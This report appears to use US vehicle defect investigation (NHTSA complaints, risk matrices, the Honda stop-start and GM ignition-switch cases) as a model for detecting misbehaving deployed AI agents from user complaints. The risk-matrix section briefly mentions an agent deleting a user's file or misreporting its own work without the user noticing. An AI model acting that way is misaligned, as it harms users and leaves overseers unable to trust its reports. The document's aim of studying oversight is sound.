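# Detecting misbehaving AI agents from user complaints: lessons from vehicle defect investigation

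## How a vehicle complaint becomes a recall

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by sending email, editing files or buying things. Developers test agents before release, but no test covers every task users will set, and some misbehaviour appears only in use. Misbehaviour here means a deployed system acting against its user's instructions or its developer's stated rules, whatever the cause. Most people who encounter it are not engineers. If they report it at all, they do so in their own words, in many different places, and often with a wrong guess at the cause. Someone has to decide when these scattered reports indicate a defect in the product.

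US vehicle safety regulators have worked on a version of this problem since 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) receives tens of thousands of complaints a year from vehicle owners, and its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) reads them for signs that a vehicle model is unsafe. This can lead to a recall, in which the manufacturer must notify owners of a safety defect and fix it for free. The fix can be a software update. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the agency and its predecessor managed recalls of more than 766 million vehicles between 1966 and 2019.

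Cars and AI agents are similar in ways that make this record a candidate model. Both are used as many copies of one design, so a design flaw can recur in any of them. The failure may be so rare that no single user could tell it from bad luck. The maker also has more data than the user. NHTSA publishes the complaints it receives, its investigation files and recall reports, so outsiders can check where the method worked and where it failed.

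### What counts as a safety defect

*Title 49—Transportation* of the U.S. Code defines "defect" to include any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials, which on its own is nearly circular. The definition of "motor vehicle safety" limits this. It refers to performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents occurring because of the design, construction, or performance" of a vehicle, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. Together, the definitions make a safety defect a flaw that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. A seat belt that gives way on impact can therefore qualify even though it causes no crashes.

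Neither definition depends on whether the manufacturer was careless. Congress set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", and courts have since had to rule on what meets the standard.

### The complaint and its readers

People can submit complaints to NHTSA through a website, a phone hotline or the mail, and the agency stores each one as a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire. They don't have to own the vehicle. *How a Vehicle Safety Complaint Becomes a Recall* (2014), a guide on the car-shopping site Cars.com, listed what the form covered at the time: the vehicle's year, make, model, mileage and identification number, the date of the incident, how fast the vehicle was going, any crash, fire or injury, and the part the owner thought was at fault.

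That last field holds a guess, because a driver whose engine dies on a motorway knows that the power went but may not know whether the fault lies in the fuel pump or the wiring. The questionnaire also has room for a free-text account, where an investigator can look for the symptoms apart from the owner's diagnosis. NHTSA encourages owners to have photographs, repair orders and police reports ready. It accepts anonymous complaints but finds them less useful, because ODI cannot call the writer back. It also asks for permission to pass the complaint to the manufacturer. Staff remove personal details from every complaint and then add it to a public database.

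NHTSA received 76,304 complaints from April 2025 to March 2026, or about 210 a day, according to its *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*. The total for 2019 was similar, at 75,267. ODI had somewhat more than 90 employees in 2020, across all its duties. Staffing at NHTSA as a whole has since fallen, from 782 full-time equivalents in 2025 to 590 in 2026, according to the agency's budget request for fiscal 2027.

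ODI sends each complaint about a named make to the division responsible for that manufacturer, where staff read new complaints daily. Complaints about tyres, child seats and other equipment go to specialists. The readers set aside complaints that the law does not cover. NHTSA's examples are complaints about the quality of seat upholstery, a bicycle, and the state of the road. In 2019, 32,482 complaints, about 43% of the total, needed further substantive review.

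According to NHTSA training slides, screeners should search the database for earlier complaints about the same model and model year, and then check its "corporate cousins", which are vehicles that share its design but are sold under another badge, such as the Ford Expedition and the Lincoln Navigator. Screeners also interview owners to verify their accounts, inspect vehicles in the field, and compare the model with similar ones from other makers.

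When an issue merits more work, ODI combines all the related complaints and other data into one file. Complaints filed under different headings look unrelated, and they become evidence of a defect only after someone notices that they describe the same fault. ODI's working test is whether the incidents appear to involve the same or a similar part, failing in the same way under the same conditions. Investigators then also check news reports, insurance records, vehicle auction sites and NHTSA's own crash databases.

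When deciding whether to open an investigation, ODI uses a risk matrix to weigh how severe a hazard is against how often it occurs. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation, as NHTSA told owners on a web page archived in 2013. Recent cases are consistent with this. *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists only 20 complaints for a query NHTSA opened in December 2025 into failures after a recall repair. *Open for Business* (2025), by the law firm Sidley Austin, describes an investigation of an automated-driving operator that NHTSA opened on a media report alone, with no crash and no complaint. If the evidence is insufficient, ODI keeps monitoring the issue and can return to it.

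### From investigation to recall

A formal defect investigation normally begins with a preliminary evaluation. The investigator writes a public opening document that defines the issue, then sends the manufacturer an information request, a letter demanding technical documents and any complaints, claims and incident reports the company has received about the issue. ODI analyses this material together with owners' reports to the government to judge whether the evidence supports a finding of unreasonable risk.

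If a case needs more data or testing, NHTSA escalates it to an engineering analysis. Investigators can then send further letters, including "peer" letters to competing manufacturers, and commission inspections, surveys or tests at the agency's Vehicle Research and Test Center. Sidley counted 28 investigations that NHTSA opened between mid-March and the end of November 2025. Seventeen were preliminary evaluations and four were engineering analyses, three of which had begun as preliminary evaluations. Most of the others concerned recalls already under way.

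Either stage can end with ODI closing the investigation for lack of evidence or with the manufacturer issuing a recall. If the evidence looks sufficient and the manufacturer has not acted, ODI may convene a panel of experts from across the agency and then send a letter requesting a recall. If that fails, NHTSA can formally decide that a defect exists and order the recall, and the Department of Justice can sue to compel it.

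Few complaints get this far. NHTSA received 76,304 complaints in those same twelve months and opened 38 investigations, or roughly one for every 2,000 complaints.

The recall starts with a report from the manufacturer to NHTSA. The federal regulation *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (NHTSA, 2020) requires the company to identify the affected vehicles, estimate what percentage of them have the defect, and describe the risk and the planned remedy. The company must also supply a chronology of the events that led to its decision, including a summary of the warranty claims and field reports and when it received them.

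The manufacturer must notify owners of the recall within 60 days of that report. If no repair is ready, it sends an interim letter and a second one later. NHTSA (2026) found that 79% of vehicle recalls filed from 2021 to 2025 had a final remedy in less than two months. Those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles, so larger recalls tended to take longer to get a remedy. The law does not require owners to bring their cars in. The average completion rate for vehicle recalls from 2024 was 73.4%, the highest in the eleven years that NHTSA charted.

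### The manufacturer's own duty and data

A recall can also start with the manufacturer, which must report safety defects it finds itself, whether or not anyone has complained to the government. NHTSA says the manufacturer must report within five working days after it "knew or should have known" that a safety defect exists. NHTSA's regulation is worded more narrowly and counts the five days from the determination that a defect is related to safety. Under that wording alone, a company could postpone the deadline by postponing its decision. The "should have known" standard prevents this, because a company that had clear evidence and failed to act is late even if it never formally decided that the defect was related to safety. ODI can open an investigation into timeliness alone, using the dated chronology in the recall report to check whether the company reported on time.

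NHTSA also has a view of what manufacturers are hearing. Congress passed a law in 2000, the TREAD Act, under which they must send the agency early warning reports, most of them quarterly. The data fall into six kinds:

- production figures, by make, model and model year;
- claims or notices alleging that a possible defect caused a death or injury;
- field reports, in which the manufacturer's staff or dealers describe a failure;
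- complaints that consumers sent to the manufacturer;
- warranty claims that the manufacturer paid, including goodwill repairs;
- claims for damage to other property, such as a garage that burned along with the car.

The full set of reporting requirements applies to larger companies, which for cars means those making 5,000 or more a year. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025), about 273 manufacturers together sent an average of some 106,000 field reports and 6,900 US death or injury claims a year between 2021 and 2023. ODI's statisticians run time-series analyses on the data to find components whose numbers have jumped.

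These reports cover far more incidents than owner complaints do, but in less detail. NHTSA receives details of each incident behind a death or injury claim, and most manufacturers must supply copies of certain field reports. For consumer complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims, it receives only counts. The rule for light vehicles, as FindLaw reproduces it, has manufacturers sort these under numbered codes for systems and components, plus fire and rollover. Manufacturers don't report complaints that fit no code. The counts also leave out the owner's description, so an unfamiliar kind of failure can go unnoticed within a familiar category.

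Manufacturers' reports to NHTSA are also slow. Under the 2026 calendar in the agency's *Early Warning Reporting*, a manufacturer that received a complaint in early January did not have to report it, as part of a total, until 3 June. The reports are largely secret too. An NHTSA manual for manufacturers lists the data on complaints, warranty claims and field reports as confidential, though anyone can read a complaint filed with the agency. So only the manufacturer sees everything in full.

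### Why most recalls come without an order

Of the 997 recalls in 2025, NHTSA classed 874 as uninfluenced. The other 123 were influenced recalls, which manufacturers file at the agency's urging during or after an investigation, still without a formal order. (The totals include tyres, child seats and other equipment, and breaches of federal safety standards as well as defects.)

The law explains much of the pattern. The manufacturer has a duty to recall from the start, and if it delays, it risks penalties on top of the cost of the repair. It can also learn what ODI suspects from each information request, and can usually check its own files to see whether ODI is right. If NHTSA can eventually order the recall, a manufacturer that expects to lose has little reason to wait.

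Some recalls classified as "uninfluenced" probably still resulted partly from pressure by the regulator. A recall counts as influenced only if there was an investigation, but ODI also meets manufacturers regularly to go over data outside any formal case, and NHTSA says that companies often chose to recall after these discussions. NHTSA credits this approach with raising the number of recalls while formal investigations declined.

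Counting recalls also understates what investigators achieve. The 123 influenced recalls of 2025 covered 15.8 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, slightly more than the 874 others combined, and were about seven times as large on average. Since 2005, influenced recalls have made up 14% of recalls and 44% of the affected products. Manufacturers find, or at least report, most defects worth recalling without prompting, but the recalls that investigators have to press for tend to be the expensive ones.

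### Exposure and reporting rate

A pile of complaints does not by itself show how dangerous a product is. Two other quantities stand between the count and the risk. Exposure is the amount of use against which one counts the reports: vehicles on the road, miles driven or, for an AI agent, sessions. The reporting rate is the share of people who experience a problem and report it. If each affected person has one failure, then

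failures per unit of exposure = complaints ÷ (reporting rate × exposure).

Suppose that two car models, A and B, have each drawn 50 complaints about stalling. The figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 50 | 50 |
| Vehicles on the road | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Complaints per 100,000 vehicles | 10 | 100 |
| Reporting rate | 1% | 20% |
| Actual failures | 5,000 | 250 |
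| Failures per 100,000 vehicles | 1,000 | 500 |

Model A stalls twice as often as model B, even though NHTSA received the same number of stalling complaints about each and B had ten times as many complaints per vehicle sold. Complaints understate A's problem more because only 1% of A's owners who experienced a stall reported it to NHTSA, compared with 20% of B's.

NHTSA can adjust for exposure reasonably well because manufacturers must report production, which lets the agency convert incident counts into rates. But the number of vehicles built only roughly measures use, since a model that has been on sale for five years has had more time to fail than one launched a few months ago.

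The reporting rate is harder to estimate because owners who don't complain leave no record. An information request helps by bringing in complaints that owners made only to the manufacturer. Comparing the vehicle with similar ones also helps. If owners of two comparable models report failures at the same rate, the ratio of the models' complaints per vehicle equals the ratio of their failures per vehicle, even if the reporting rate is unknown. The comparison is unreliable when something prompts owners of one model to complain more, such as a story on the evening news, because complaints can then rise without any increase in failures.

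## How investigators decide what to open: the risk matrix and the Honda engine-restart case

No fixed number or rate of complaints triggers an investigation, so ODI has to judge how badly a suspected defect could hurt someone, whether the driver would have any warning, and how often it occurs. These judgments produce a score, which people use to help decide whether to investigate.

### The risk matrix

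ODI combines these judgements in its risk matrix, with severity in the rows and frequency in the columns. NHTSA published a generic version in 2020. Red marks the most serious issues and green marks the least serious.

| Severity level | Warning to the driver | Possible injury | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 4 | Frequency 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None or poor | Severe or fatal | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
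| 4 | None or poor | Moderate | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 3 | Reasonable or good | Severe or fatal | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Reasonable or good | Moderate | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| 1 | Not considered | Minor | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

NHTSA calls the second column "detectability". A condition is detectable if a typical driver or passenger would notice a warning light, a message, an abnormal noise or a change in how the vehicle handles. The injury grades come from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which crash researchers use to rate injuries from 1 (minor) upwards. ODI treats grade 2 as moderate and grade 3 or above, including death, as severe.

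The colour depends on the sum of the severity and frequency levels. A total of six is yellow, anything higher is red, and anything lower is green. A fault that could kill without warning has severity level 5, so it is yellow at the lowest frequency and red at all the others. It is never green, probably because a driver who gets no warning cannot pull over or book a repair, so only the rarity of the failure limits the harm. A fault that could kill but gives good warning has severity level 3 and turns red only at the fourth frequency level.

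In this scheme, lack of warning raises a fault by two severity levels, while going from moderate to severe injury raises it by one. A fault that gives no warning and can cause moderate injuries is therefore rated more severe than a noticeable one that can cause death.

Investigators who used this scale for AI agents and estimated frequency from complaints would underestimate how often some failures happen. A driver who had no warning of a stall still notices the stall and can complain about it, but a user may never learn that an agent deleted a file or misreported its own work. The lack of detectability that raises the severity of such a failure also reduces the number of complaints about it.

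Frequency in the matrix is a normalised rate, based on the number of incidents in a defined period. The generic matrix has no cut-offs between its five levels. ODI sets the cut-offs in separate matrices for particular hazards, such as loss of steering, or components, such as service brakes, and revises them as vehicles change. An outsider with only the generic matrix can see which facts would push a case towards red, but cannot work out which colour the case would get.

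A red score does not determine the outcome either. ODI defined red as needing investigative action, but its procedure did not require anyone to open an investigation. The Department of Transportation's inspector general described the next steps in a 2023 audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*. The investigator also calculates a priority score, which ranks the issue against others under review, and takes a red issue to the division chief. ODI's managers discuss candidates at a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting, and the director decides which to investigate. An issue could also reach the meeting because it was of "high interest", a category that ODI had not defined. Staff told the auditors that media attention or a connection with driver-assistance systems could qualify an issue.

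The same factors can lead ODI to close a case. ODI closed a preliminary evaluation of slack seat belts in 2014 and 2015 Jeep Grand Cherokees and Dodge Durangos without further action. According to the inspector general, ODI cited the detectability of the condition, the frequency and declining trend of failures, and the lack of injuries.

### The Honda and Acura engines that did not restart

Many recent cars save fuel by shutting off the engine when the car stops and restarting it when the driver releases the brake. In some Hondas and Acuras, the engine shut off and did not restart. This case has run since 2022 and shows what can move an investigation to the next stage when few people have been hurt.

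ODI opened a preliminary evaluation on 3 June 2022. The opening document, NHTSA's *No Restart After Auto Start/Stop Engages* (2022), lists 221 complaints about Honda Pilots and no crashes. Some owners said they had needed a jump start. ODI had already met Honda several times about the problem. Honda had found that its customers' allegations matched the pattern in the complaints and early warning reports, and it told ODI that other models with the same engine and gearbox failed in the same way.

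In January 2023, Honda sent dealers service bulletins, which are instructions for repairing a recurring problem, but did not issue a recall. Dealers were to update the engine software first and, if that failed, replace parts of the starter system and adjust the valves, depending on the model. Honda also extended the warranty to ten years for vehicles that needed those further repairs.

Complaints kept coming, many from owners who said their cars had already received the repair. On 26 March 2025, ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to NHTSA's *No Restart After Auto Start/Stop Engages* (2025), the analysis was meant to consider the potential defect further and gather more data on whether Honda's service campaign worked. ODI also widened the case to every model in the bulletins and to newer vehicles of substantially similar design.

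On 16 November 2026 NHTSA announced another engineering analysis, of 1,033,632 vehicles from model years 2024 to 2026. The 2025 analysis was still under way and already covered the same models except those from 2026. NHTSA separated the newer vehicles because their failures appeared to have different root causes and to respond differently to repairs, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe into 1 Million Hondas Over Auto Stop-Start Failures* (2026). Complaints could alert ODI to the failures, but owners in both groups described much the same symptom, so ODI would have found it hard to distinguish the causes using complaints alone.

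| | June 2022 | March 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis | Separate engineering analysis |
| Vehicles | 2016–2020 Honda Pilot | Six Honda and Acura models, 2015–2025 | Five Honda and Acura models, 2024–2026 |
| Number of vehicles | 194,731 | 2,209,466 | 1,033,632 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 221 | 1,348 | 701 |
| Complaints per 100,000 vehicles | 113 | 61 | 68 |
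| Crashes or fires | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Injuries | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The complaint rate fell by almost half between the first stage and the second. Much of the drop may come from the wider scope, since ODI added models with fewer complaints per vehicle and cars too new to have had much time to fail. ODI's stated reason for the upgrade was that complaints continued after the repair, a factor the risk matrix doesn't include, rather than that the rate was rising.

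The rate in the 2026 analysis is close to the 2025 rate, but the vehicles had been on the road for at most about three years, compared with up to a decade for the oldest in the earlier group. The newer vehicles therefore probably drew more complaints per year of use. News of the earlier investigation could have prompted more owners to report, so the newer vehicles may not have failed more often.

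Honda has also been looking for the cause. In a message titled *Request for Visit*, it asked dealers to help find certain 2023–2025 Odysseys, Passports and Ridgelines whose owners had complained of the failure.

There was still no recall on 19 November, when Potter reported on the new analysis in *Over 1 Million Honda And Acura Vehicles Face Start/Stop Failure*. Honda and Acura had issued further service bulletins in 2026, but Acura warned that parts were scarce. Dealers were to give priority to cars that already showed symptoms, and owners were to switch off the stop-start system in the meantime. Acura said in its public bulletin that it would notify owners only once it had enough parts. A recall would have required the company to write to owners within 60 days, even if no repair was ready.

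### Where the case might fall in the matrix

The opening documents of 2022 and 2025 contain no matrix score. The placing that follows is an illustration, not ODI's own assessment.

The car is standing still when the engine fails to restart, so the most likely cause of injury is another vehicle hitting it. The 2025 document reports two injuries but not their severity. Suppose ODI expected moderate injuries.

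The harder judgement is whether the driver has warning. Rivers (2026), in *1 Million Hondas Under Investigation Over Start/Stop Glitch*, quotes an owner who wrote, "Theres no warning, message or problems on the dash." By that account, detectability is poor and the severity level is 4. Another owner in the article had the failure so regularly that they began switching the system off before every drive. The 2026 bulletins also list slow cranking as a symptom, which a driver might notice before the engine fails to start at all. An investigator who gave weight to these facts could call the condition reasonably detectable, which would make the severity level 2.

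The published matrix does not show which frequency level corresponds to 68 complaints per 100,000 vehicles. If it were the middle level, the case would be red at severity level 4 and green at level 2. Two investigators who agreed on every complaint could therefore reach opposite colours if they disagreed about what counts as a warning. If they expected severe injuries, the colours would be red and yellow instead.

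### From 75,267 complaints to 37 investigations

Of the 75,267 complaints in 2019, 32,482 needed further review. ODI opened 37 new investigations that year, or one for every 878 complaints reviewed further. It also processed 966 recalls, covering 38.6 million vehicles and 14.4 million pieces of equipment. Recalls outnumbered new investigations by 26 to one, so they are not the last step of a process that starts with complaints.

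NHTSA reported in its 2020 account that it had opened 37 investigations in 2019, but wrote in a footnote to the same document that only 88 formal investigations "were necessary" that year. The inspector general then wrote that ODI had opened 88. This contradicts the auditors' own data, which show 69 cases opened in 2018 and 2019 together. The 88 probably included every investigation active at some point in 2019, with 37 new ones and 51 left over from earlier years.

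### What the 2023 audit found

NHTSA began restructuring ODI in 2016, a year after an audit criticised its handling of General Motors' faulty ignition switches. The inspector general's staff returned in 2021 to see whether the new process worked. They randomly sampled 27 of the 69 cases opened in 2018 and 2019, then picked eight of the 31 opened in 2021, all from early in the year so that there would be more to review.

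Thirty-three of the 35 investigations missed their completion targets. ODI aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in 120 days and an engineering analysis in 365. The sample also included recall queries, which examine whether an earlier recall covered the right vehicles and fixed them, and defect petitions, in which a member of the public asks NHTSA to investigate.

| Type of investigation | Target, in days | Average days open, 2018–2019 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
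|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Recall query | 120 | 488 | None sampled |
| Defect petition | 120 | 339 | 175 (one case) |

These averages understate how long the work took, because 15 of the 35 investigations were still open when the auditors counted. The lower figures for 2021 are also weak evidence of improvement, since those investigations started later and had less time to accumulate long delays.

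ODI staff blamed limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow internal approvals and extensions for manufacturers. They also said managers needed time to word petition refusals tactfully.

The auditors also found gaps at the earlier stage, where ODI decides which investigations to open. In September 2021, ODI had 182 issues under review, and 74 (41%) had no priority score. The share without a score ranged from 16% in one division to 61% in another. The unscored issues included allegations of fires, fuel leaks and child seats that separated from their bases. The auditors also looked for matrix scores in ODI's issues database for 30 investigations and found that ODI had not recorded one for 13 of them.

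A missing score matters because the ranking is supposed to put the worst issues first. The inspector general also tracked the ten issues with the highest priority scores, two from each division. More than eight months later, ODI was still reviewing five of them and had not opened investigations into them, although three had a red matrix score.

Some delays came from informal dealings with manufacturers. In one case, ODI declined to open an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act soon. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember discussing the issue. In another, ODI gave a manufacturer time to repair more vehicles under a service bulletin before taking the issue further. ODI eventually opened an investigation, and the auditors concluded that the informal approach had delayed the recall. Honda's 2023 bulletins also came before any recall, but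 ODI already had a formal investigation open.

The auditors examined whether ODI followed its own procedures and deadlines, so their findings do not show how many dangerous defects it missed. An investigator can judge a hazard correctly without filling in the score. But when the scores and meeting notes are missing, nobody else can check the judgement, and a successor may not know it was made.

### NHTSA's reply and the recommendations

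The inspector general made 12 recommendations, including specific guidance on when to open an investigation, a definition of "high interest", and a requirement to keep the information behind each decision. NHTSA accepted ten in full and an eleventh in part. For the eleventh, it agreed to reconsider whether its deadlines were realistic, but only partly agreed to develop a plan for meeting them.

NHTSA rejected the recommendation to adopt a consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers over potential defects. It argued that its existing investigative procedures and training were enough to reach an appropriate safety outcome, but agreed to record the results of negotiations. When the audit came out on 31 May 2023, the inspector general classed all 12 recommendations as "resolved but open", meaning that the auditors accepted NHTSA's planned response to each but were waiting for the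 agency to complete it. NHTSA had asked the auditors to close seven of the recommendations immediately.

### Staff and workload

More staff had not led to more investigations. The auditors found that ODI's investigative, recall and trend-analysis divisions grew from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021. ODI opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations and five engineering analyses a year from 2015 to 2017, and 17 evaluations and four analyses a year from 2018 to 2021.

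That is consistent with NHTSA's view that its regular talks with manufacturers make many formal investigations unnecessary. However, ODI let individual investigators decide whether to document their communications with manufacturers, and the auditors found meetings with no record, so outsiders have little way to check how many recalls the talks produced.

ODI received almost as many complaints and opened almost as many investigations in the year to March 2026 as in 2019, but NHTSA's total staff fell by about a quarter between 2025 and 2026. If ODI still had the 88 employees it had in 2021, each would have about 870 complaints a year, on top of investigations and recalls. If its staff had shrunk in proportion to the rest of the agency, each would have about 1,150.

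The Honda case suggests that ODI's investigations remained slow after the audit. ODI took 1,027 days to move from the preliminary evaluation to the first engineering analysis, more than eight times its 120-day target. NHTSA announced the second engineering analysis 600 days after the first began.

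## The GM ignition switch: a decade of misfiled reports

Owners of the Hondas that failed to restart described much the same symptom, so ODI could see that their complaints belonged together. A faulty ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars was harder to recognise. From 2003 to early 2014, NHTSA received reports of engines that cut out and reports of airbags that did not inflate, but its staff never investigated the switch that could cause both. By then they had early warning reports as well as owner complaints. Congress had created the early warning reports after NHTSA was slow to act on defective Firestone tyres.

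### The Firestone tyres and the TREAD Act

Samuel Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, spotted the tyre problem before NHTSA did. In July 1998 a claims handler asked him to look into tread failures on Firestone tyres, and he found cases going back to 1992, according to a case study from Auburn University. He emailed NHTSA about 21 cases, 14 of them involving Ford Explorers. In 1999 he phoned twice to report 45 more.

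NHTSA took no action. In the hearing record of the House Committee on Commerce (2001), the agency's administrator, Sue Bailey, testified that an employee had analysed the email and written a memo about it, then corrected herself because the memo was written in August 2000, two years after the email. The employee did not remember receiving the email, and NHTSA had no record of the calls. The official who supervised ODI told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that State Farm's warning was "news to me".

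Bailey argued that the evidence had been too thin. By the end of 1999, NHTSA had received 46 reports in nine years about 47 million tyres, or roughly one per million, and any tyre can fail. But few of the people affected had told NHTSA. Firestone had 772 claims for 1999 alone, according to a chart that a congressman cited at the hearing. State Farm probably saw the pattern early because its customers had to report a crash to be paid, whereas reporting to NHTSA was voluntary.

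On 7 February 2000 the Houston television station KHOU broadcast an investigation of Firestone tyres, and complaints rose quickly. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation in May, and Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres in August. By January 2001 NHTSA had about 4,300 complaints alleging 148 deaths, according to *Firestone Tire Recall*, a report to Congress by Rothberg, Bass and Thompson (2001).

Congress passed the TREAD Act that autumn. Until then, manufacturers did not routinely have to tell NHTSA about injury claims, lawsuits or safety campaigns abroad. Ford had begun replacing Firestone tyres on Explorers around the Persian Gulf in 1999 without having to notify the agency. The act led to the early warning reports and raised the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations from $925,000 to $15 million. The Department of Transportation had asked for power to require reports from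 insurers, but the reporting duties that Rothberg and colleagues describe in the final law apply to manufacturers.

### The switch and the reports about it

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related GM models turned too easily. A driver's knee on the key ring, or a bump in the road, could move it from "run" to "accessory" or "off". This shut down the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags, so a driver could lose control at speed and then crash without a working airbag.

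*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, traces what NHTSA received about these cars and what its staff did with it. Some owners had worked out the cause. In June 2005, one sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, in which she called the problem "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one." Her Cobalt had turned off three times while she was driving, and the dealer's service manager had turned the switch by hitting her keychain with his knee.

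Other reports were just as clear, but the people who filed them chose headings that had little to do with each other.

| Date | What the report described | Who chose the heading | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | An Ion's engine shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | ODI's contractors | "Unknown or Other" and "Exterior Lighting: Headlights: Switch" |
| March 2005 | A GM employee's knee hit the key holder, and a Cobalt stalled on a highway | GM | "Engine and Engine Cooling" |
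| February 2007 | A bulletin for dealers on keys that turned inadvertently and cut electrical systems | GM | "Steering" |
| May 2007 | A GM employee's knee hit the key ring, and a Pontiac Solstice turned off | GM | "Electrical" |
| June 2007 | A Cobalt crashed with the switch in "accessory", the airbags did not inflate, and someone died | GM | None of the listed systems |

Of these headings, only "Electrical" was an obvious place to look for ignition faults. GM's list had no heading for the ignition switch itself.

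The last report in the table included the findings of a Wisconsin state trooper who had investigated the crash. The trooper searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about 2005 Cobalts whose ignition had turned off during driving. In three of them, the owner mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. The trooper concluded that the key had probably slipped to "accessory" and stopped the airbags from working. The trooper had used NHTSA's own complaints to connect the ignition problem to the airbag failure seven years before the recall.

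Between January 2003 and 7 February 2014, ODI received 9,266 complaints about the cars that GM later recalled. From 2003 to 2013 it also received about 15,600 field reports from GM staff and other sources outside the dealerships, and about 2,000 reports of death or injury claims. These totals cover every kind of problem with the cars, so they overstate how much evidence ODI had of the switch defect. The auditors did not say how many of the complaints and reports concerned the switch.

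The problems also looked less serious in the complaints than in GM's death and injury reports. Only three of the 9,266 complaints mentioned a death, compared with about 90 of GM's reports.

### The decisions of 2007 and 2010

ODI came close to investigating the airbags. In March 2007 an analyst reported a trend of Cobalt airbags failing to inflate, and staff met with GM about it but did not ask the company to follow up. In September a screener proposed an investigation of Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths.

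ODI's Defects Assessment Panel, which decided on such proposals, declined it in November and did not record why. Staff later told the inspector general that the panel had thought the airbags did not deploy because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An airbag investigator had also argued against the proposal because the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars.

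The panel did not know about the switch, although ODI had the evidence. Two employees reviewed the documents on the Wisconsin crash that year, and neither noted the trooper's finding. One noticed that the car's power had been in "accessory" mode but blamed the airbag failure on a long delay between the first and final impacts.

In April 2007, NHTSA's own crash investigators had named movement of the switch as a possible cause. The investigators told the auditors they had sent their report to ODI, but ODI said its staff had not reviewed it. The file for the September proposal also contained an interview with an owner who mentioned the report.

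NHTSA's head of enforcement was not at the panel meeting. He cited the reports of fatal crashes and told ODI that the proposal "looks like one we want to jump on". ODI assigned the proposal's author, a screener, to monitor the issue. The screener left the agency in 2008, and nobody took over the monitoring.

ODI had another chance to catch the defect after a fatal Cobalt crash in April 2009, in which the switch was again in the accessory position and the airbags did not inflate. Two staff members looked at the crash investigators' findings in February 2010, but neither reported the results. One said that screening was not his job. The other did not recall the review and said he would have noted only matters in his own area. That area was engines, power trains and speed control, which arguably included a switch that shut off the engine.

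New complaints led a screener to reconsider the airbag proposal that same month. The airbag investigator updated his figures and found that the complaint rate was falling, so the screener dropped the idea.

The complaint rate was a poor guide in ODI's 2011 analysis of 22 vehicles. The Cobalt ranked only 15th for airbag complaints, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the early warning data. People who die in a crash cannot complain, and their families may go to the manufacturer or a lawyer instead of NHTSA.

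From mid-2012, GM sent most of its documents in a newer Microsoft Word format that ODI's text filter could not read. The auditors thought 13 Cobalt field reports that GM had filed under airbags might involve the switch, but ODI had reviewed only one of them because of the filter problem. Staff did not notice the problem until after the recall.

### The recall, the deaths and the penalties

On 7 February 2014 GM told NHTSA that it would recall certain Cobalts and Pontiac G5s. It widened the recall later that month to the Ion and other models, and again in March to later model years. PBS (2014) put the number of cars at 2.6 million. The inspector general's figure of 8.7 million for ignition switch recalls since February 2014 probably includes later campaigns.

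By 12 June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries. GM paid NHTSA a $35 million civil penalty in 2014. In 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million in a deal with federal prosecutors, who deferred a criminal case against the company.

People still dispute how much of the delay was NHTSA's fault. The Republican majority on a House committee concluded in September 2014 that the agency should have found the defect seven years before the recall. According to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* (2015), NHTSA admitted that it had missed clues and misunderstood the technology, but said that GM had hidden some of the information it needed. The inspector general's audit did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it should have, but it does show that NHTSA had enough information in 2007 to connect the switch with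 the airbags.

### What the 2015 audit found about coding

The same weaknesses affected ODI's work on other cars. Manufacturers had 24 headings for reporting vehicle problems, while ODI estimated that an average vehicle could have more than 15,000 components. ODI staff told the inspector general that a company could reasonably file a fault in a seat-mounted airbag part under airbags, seats or the electrical system. When companies asked which heading to use, ODI let them decide. Its investigative chiefs said the resulting totals were of little use.

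Some manufacturers also appeared to word reports to make problems look less serious. According to ODI staff, companies avoided the word "fire" in field reports and used phrases such as "strange odor" so that incidents would not count as fires.

ODI rarely checked the early warning data that manufacturers submitted. It had never used its power to inspect their records of this data, and its director said the office relied on an "honor system". ODI asked for the documents behind manufacturers' figures about 23 times a year from 2006 to 2009, but only about four times a year from 2010 to 2014, which staff blamed on their workload. One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. In late 2011 or early 2012, ODI employees asked the company about inconsistencies, but the office took no enforcement action until the company reported the omission itself in October 2014.

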